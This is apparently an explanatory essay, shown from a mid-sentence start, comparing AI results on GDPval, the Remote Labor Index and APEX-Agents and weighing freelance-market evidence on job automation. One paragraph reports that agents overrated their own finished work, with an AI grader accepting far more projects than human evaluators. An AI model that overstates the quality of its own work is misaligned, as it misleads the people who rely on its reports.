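where M is the AI's working time, R is the time to review, H is the time a person needs to do the task, and w is the probability that the AI's work is good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues measured an average of 404 minutes for H and 109 minutes for R. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, so the total was around 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%. If w rises to 85% and nothing else changes, the total drops to about 174 minutes. The worker then spends over 60% of the remaining time on checking.

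### The Remote Labor Index: real freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses 240 projects, most of which clients had already paid for. The projects came mainly from experienced workers on the freelance platform Upwork. Each has a brief, the necessary files and the finished work that a professional delivered. The projects took people 29 hours on average, though half took less than 12, and they include animated advertisements, product designs, floor plans and music.

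Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the majority judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Evaluators agreed 94% of the time, probably because most of the AI's failures were obvious. For example, one agent delivered an eight-second video instead of the eight-minute one the client wanted.

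The best agent in the first round, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. These were cheaper than average, so it earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%.

### Scores in 2026

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed both tests in February, along with APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The table shows the best published score at each point.

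| Test | First results, 2025 | February 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, wins or ties | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (Manus) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| APEX-Agents | | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 75.5% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |

The GDPval score comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the newer Remote Labor Index results, including 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. With 240 projects, Fable 5's true rate could be between about 12% and 21%. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the best rate today is probably higher.

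Better conditions explain some of the improvement. In the first evaluations, agents had an hour per project and little relevant software. They now have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticises the work until it approves the result or the budget runs out. But Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 already had the extra time and software when it scored 4%, so most of the rise since then probably comes from better models and the critic.

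APEX-Agents is more like a real office because it gives an AI folders full of irrelevant documents and half-finished projects. Even so, the best score has more than doubled since February, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Mercor has revised the tasks since then, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

GDPval may be becoming less useful for comparing the newest models. OpenAI left it out of the results it published with GPT-6 Astra in September. On an adapted version, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Astra about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra took about half as many steps per task, which may explain its lower score. On a test built from multi-week projects with thousands of files, Astra scored about 90 points higher than Sol.

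### Why the same model scored 85% and 6%

Stricter grading can't explain much of the gap. Both tests compare the AI's work with a professional's, and on GDPval a usable report still loses if the professional's is better.

Project length doesn't explain much either. GDPval scores fall as tasks get longer, but on the Remote Labor Index an AI is no less likely to succeed at a project that took a person 60 hours than at one that took five. The freelance briefs also aren't especially vague, since both tests either supply all the information the AI needs or let it search the web.

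The most likely explanation is that GDPval tasks mostly involve documents, spreadsheets and slides, while Remote Labor Index projects mostly involve visual or audio work. One project required a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator rather than from its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. AI also still fails at some work that skilled people do quickly, such as transcribing music from a recording or testing a fast-moving game.

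Office work avoids only part of the problem Moravec described, because much of it still requires sight and hearing, though not manual dexterity. The agents may be at a further disadvantage because some of the usual design programs, including Photoshop, don't run on the Linux computers they use.

This also limits what the low freelance scores show about open-ended work. An AI that fails to animate an advertisement from a clear brief may be bad at animation, so its failure is little evidence of how well it would handle an unclear brief.

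### What set tasks leave out

The 220 graded GDPval tasks cover only 14% of the tasks that O*NET lists for the 44 occupations. GDPval leaves out work that requires private information, a company's own software or talking to people, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out teamwork and contact with clients. Both benchmarks give the AI a written brief, although working out what the brief should say is often a large part of the job.

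Patwardhan and colleagues tested this by cutting the GDPval instructions to 42% of their original length, removing hints such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Newer models may cope better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as asking focused questions when the answer could change the result, and continuing other parts of the work while it waits. This is the company's own account, and repeating the short-instruction test with Astra would be more informative.

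Clients also don't always know what to ask. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes a tax test in which a client called Anna, who moved out of her flat in August 2024, asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but didn't mention that she would lose it if the sale was delayed past August 2027. A good adviser would have warned her. The omission is a real weakness, though Surge AI has an interest in finding weaknesses because it sells training data for such tasks.

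An employee also remembers months of conversations, abandoned plans and colleagues' preferences. GPT-6 Astra can keep notes during long coding sessions and search its earlier work, so it no longer has to fit everything into one summary. But notes help only with what the AI has seen, and much of what an experienced employee knows about a company comes from meetings and corridor conversations that nobody recorded.

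Learning on the job is no longer as clear a weakness for AI as it was. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI can explore unfamiliar environments and work out how to solve them, and it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. But someone solving a puzzle soon finds out whether an idea worked, whereas a marketing manager may wait months and still not know why it did or didn't. The Remote Labor Index excludes some work for this reason, such as improving a website's position in search results.

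AI agents also have trouble noticing their own mistakes. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, so it added the critic. Its AI grader accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's finished projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. Developers can partly change this behavior. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files carefully before submitting them, the share of tasks in which it looked at its own pages rose from 15% to 97%. Its success rate against professionals rose by only five percentage points, so looking at the work did not fix most of its problems.

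### An open-ended job: AI research

AI research is a useful test because it is done on computers, it needs little eyesight, and the people who build AI know the work well. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors judged the results. Without help, the agents did all the engineering, which is the part of research that is easiest to specify and check, but the authors rejected both answers. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may prefer answers that resemble their own.

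Even listing the tasks in such a job is hard. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, Epoch AI divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each one, but asks readers to point out any it missed. An AI could score well on every listed task and still fail at those left off.

### Have employers replaced jobs or parts of jobs?

Freelance work should show AI's effects early, because clients can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied about 2.3 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7% in the work most exposed to language models. Hourly rates also became a better predictor of who got hired, while qualifications and past ratings became less useful, apparently because clients cared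 less about expertise once AI could supply some of it.

Other counts show steeper declines. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that writing projects posted on Upwork fell by 32% in 2025, and translation projects by 20%. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. These are raw counts, so some of the decline may be unrelated to AI. But Upwork's managers told investors that AI was reducing contracts worth $500 or less. This fits the test results, since small contracts tend to be for short, clearly defined tasks.

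Larger projects have fared better, at least where they involve AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects have bigger budgets and take more hours. That suggests some clients are paying people to do new things with AI, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in this finding.

The clearest change inside companies is in how people divide up their work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied the use of OpenAI's Codex, a tool that carries out tasks on a user's computer. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The study measures what people ask for, not the quality of the results, but it suggests that many workers now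 spend part of their day assigning work to AI instead of doing it themselves.

An employer can cut jobs even if AI can't do any one of them. In the GDPval calculation, AI that is good enough 85% of the time reduces the time for a task from 404 minutes to 174, including checking and repairs. If ten people did nothing but such tasks, four or five could do the same work with AI. Whether the employer dismisses the others or takes on more work depends on demand.

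### Will office jobs go first?

Erdil's argument suggests that office jobs will be automated before manual ones, because reasoning and writing are evolutionarily new and there is plenty of text to learn from. Test results support him on individual tasks. On GDPval, AI went from roughly even with professionals to clearly ahead in less than a year, while robots still fail at a large share of ordinary chores. Moravec's own account supports this view less than people often assume, because he also counted social interaction among the hardest skills, and many office jobs consist largely of dealing with people.

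On the other view, AI is held back mainly by how open-ended the work is, and less by whether it is physical. A robot that does one fixed job in one factory might then replace a human worker before any AI replaces a project manager. The agents' failure with the two unpublished papers and the drop in GPT-5's performance with shorter instructions both support this view. It also fits Narayanan's emphasis on verifiers, since open-ended work is usually hard to check.

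The gap between 85% and 6% overstates the evidence for this second view, because most of the gap seems to come from tasks involving images, sound and 3D models. The view rests mainly on a few small studies, some of which tested models that are no longer the best. But the freelance figures also support it. AI now does many office tasks as well as professionals, yet the losses so far are concentrated in small contracts and entry-level projects, where someone else has already decided what needs doing.

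Change may also come too gradually for any occupation to disappear at once. Mertens and colleagues found that AI has improved steadily across many text tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in particular kinds of work. If that continues, office jobs will lose their most clearly defined tasks first. The people who keep those jobs will spend more time talking to clients, deciding what to do and checking the AI's work, and these are the parts of office work that the tests measure least.
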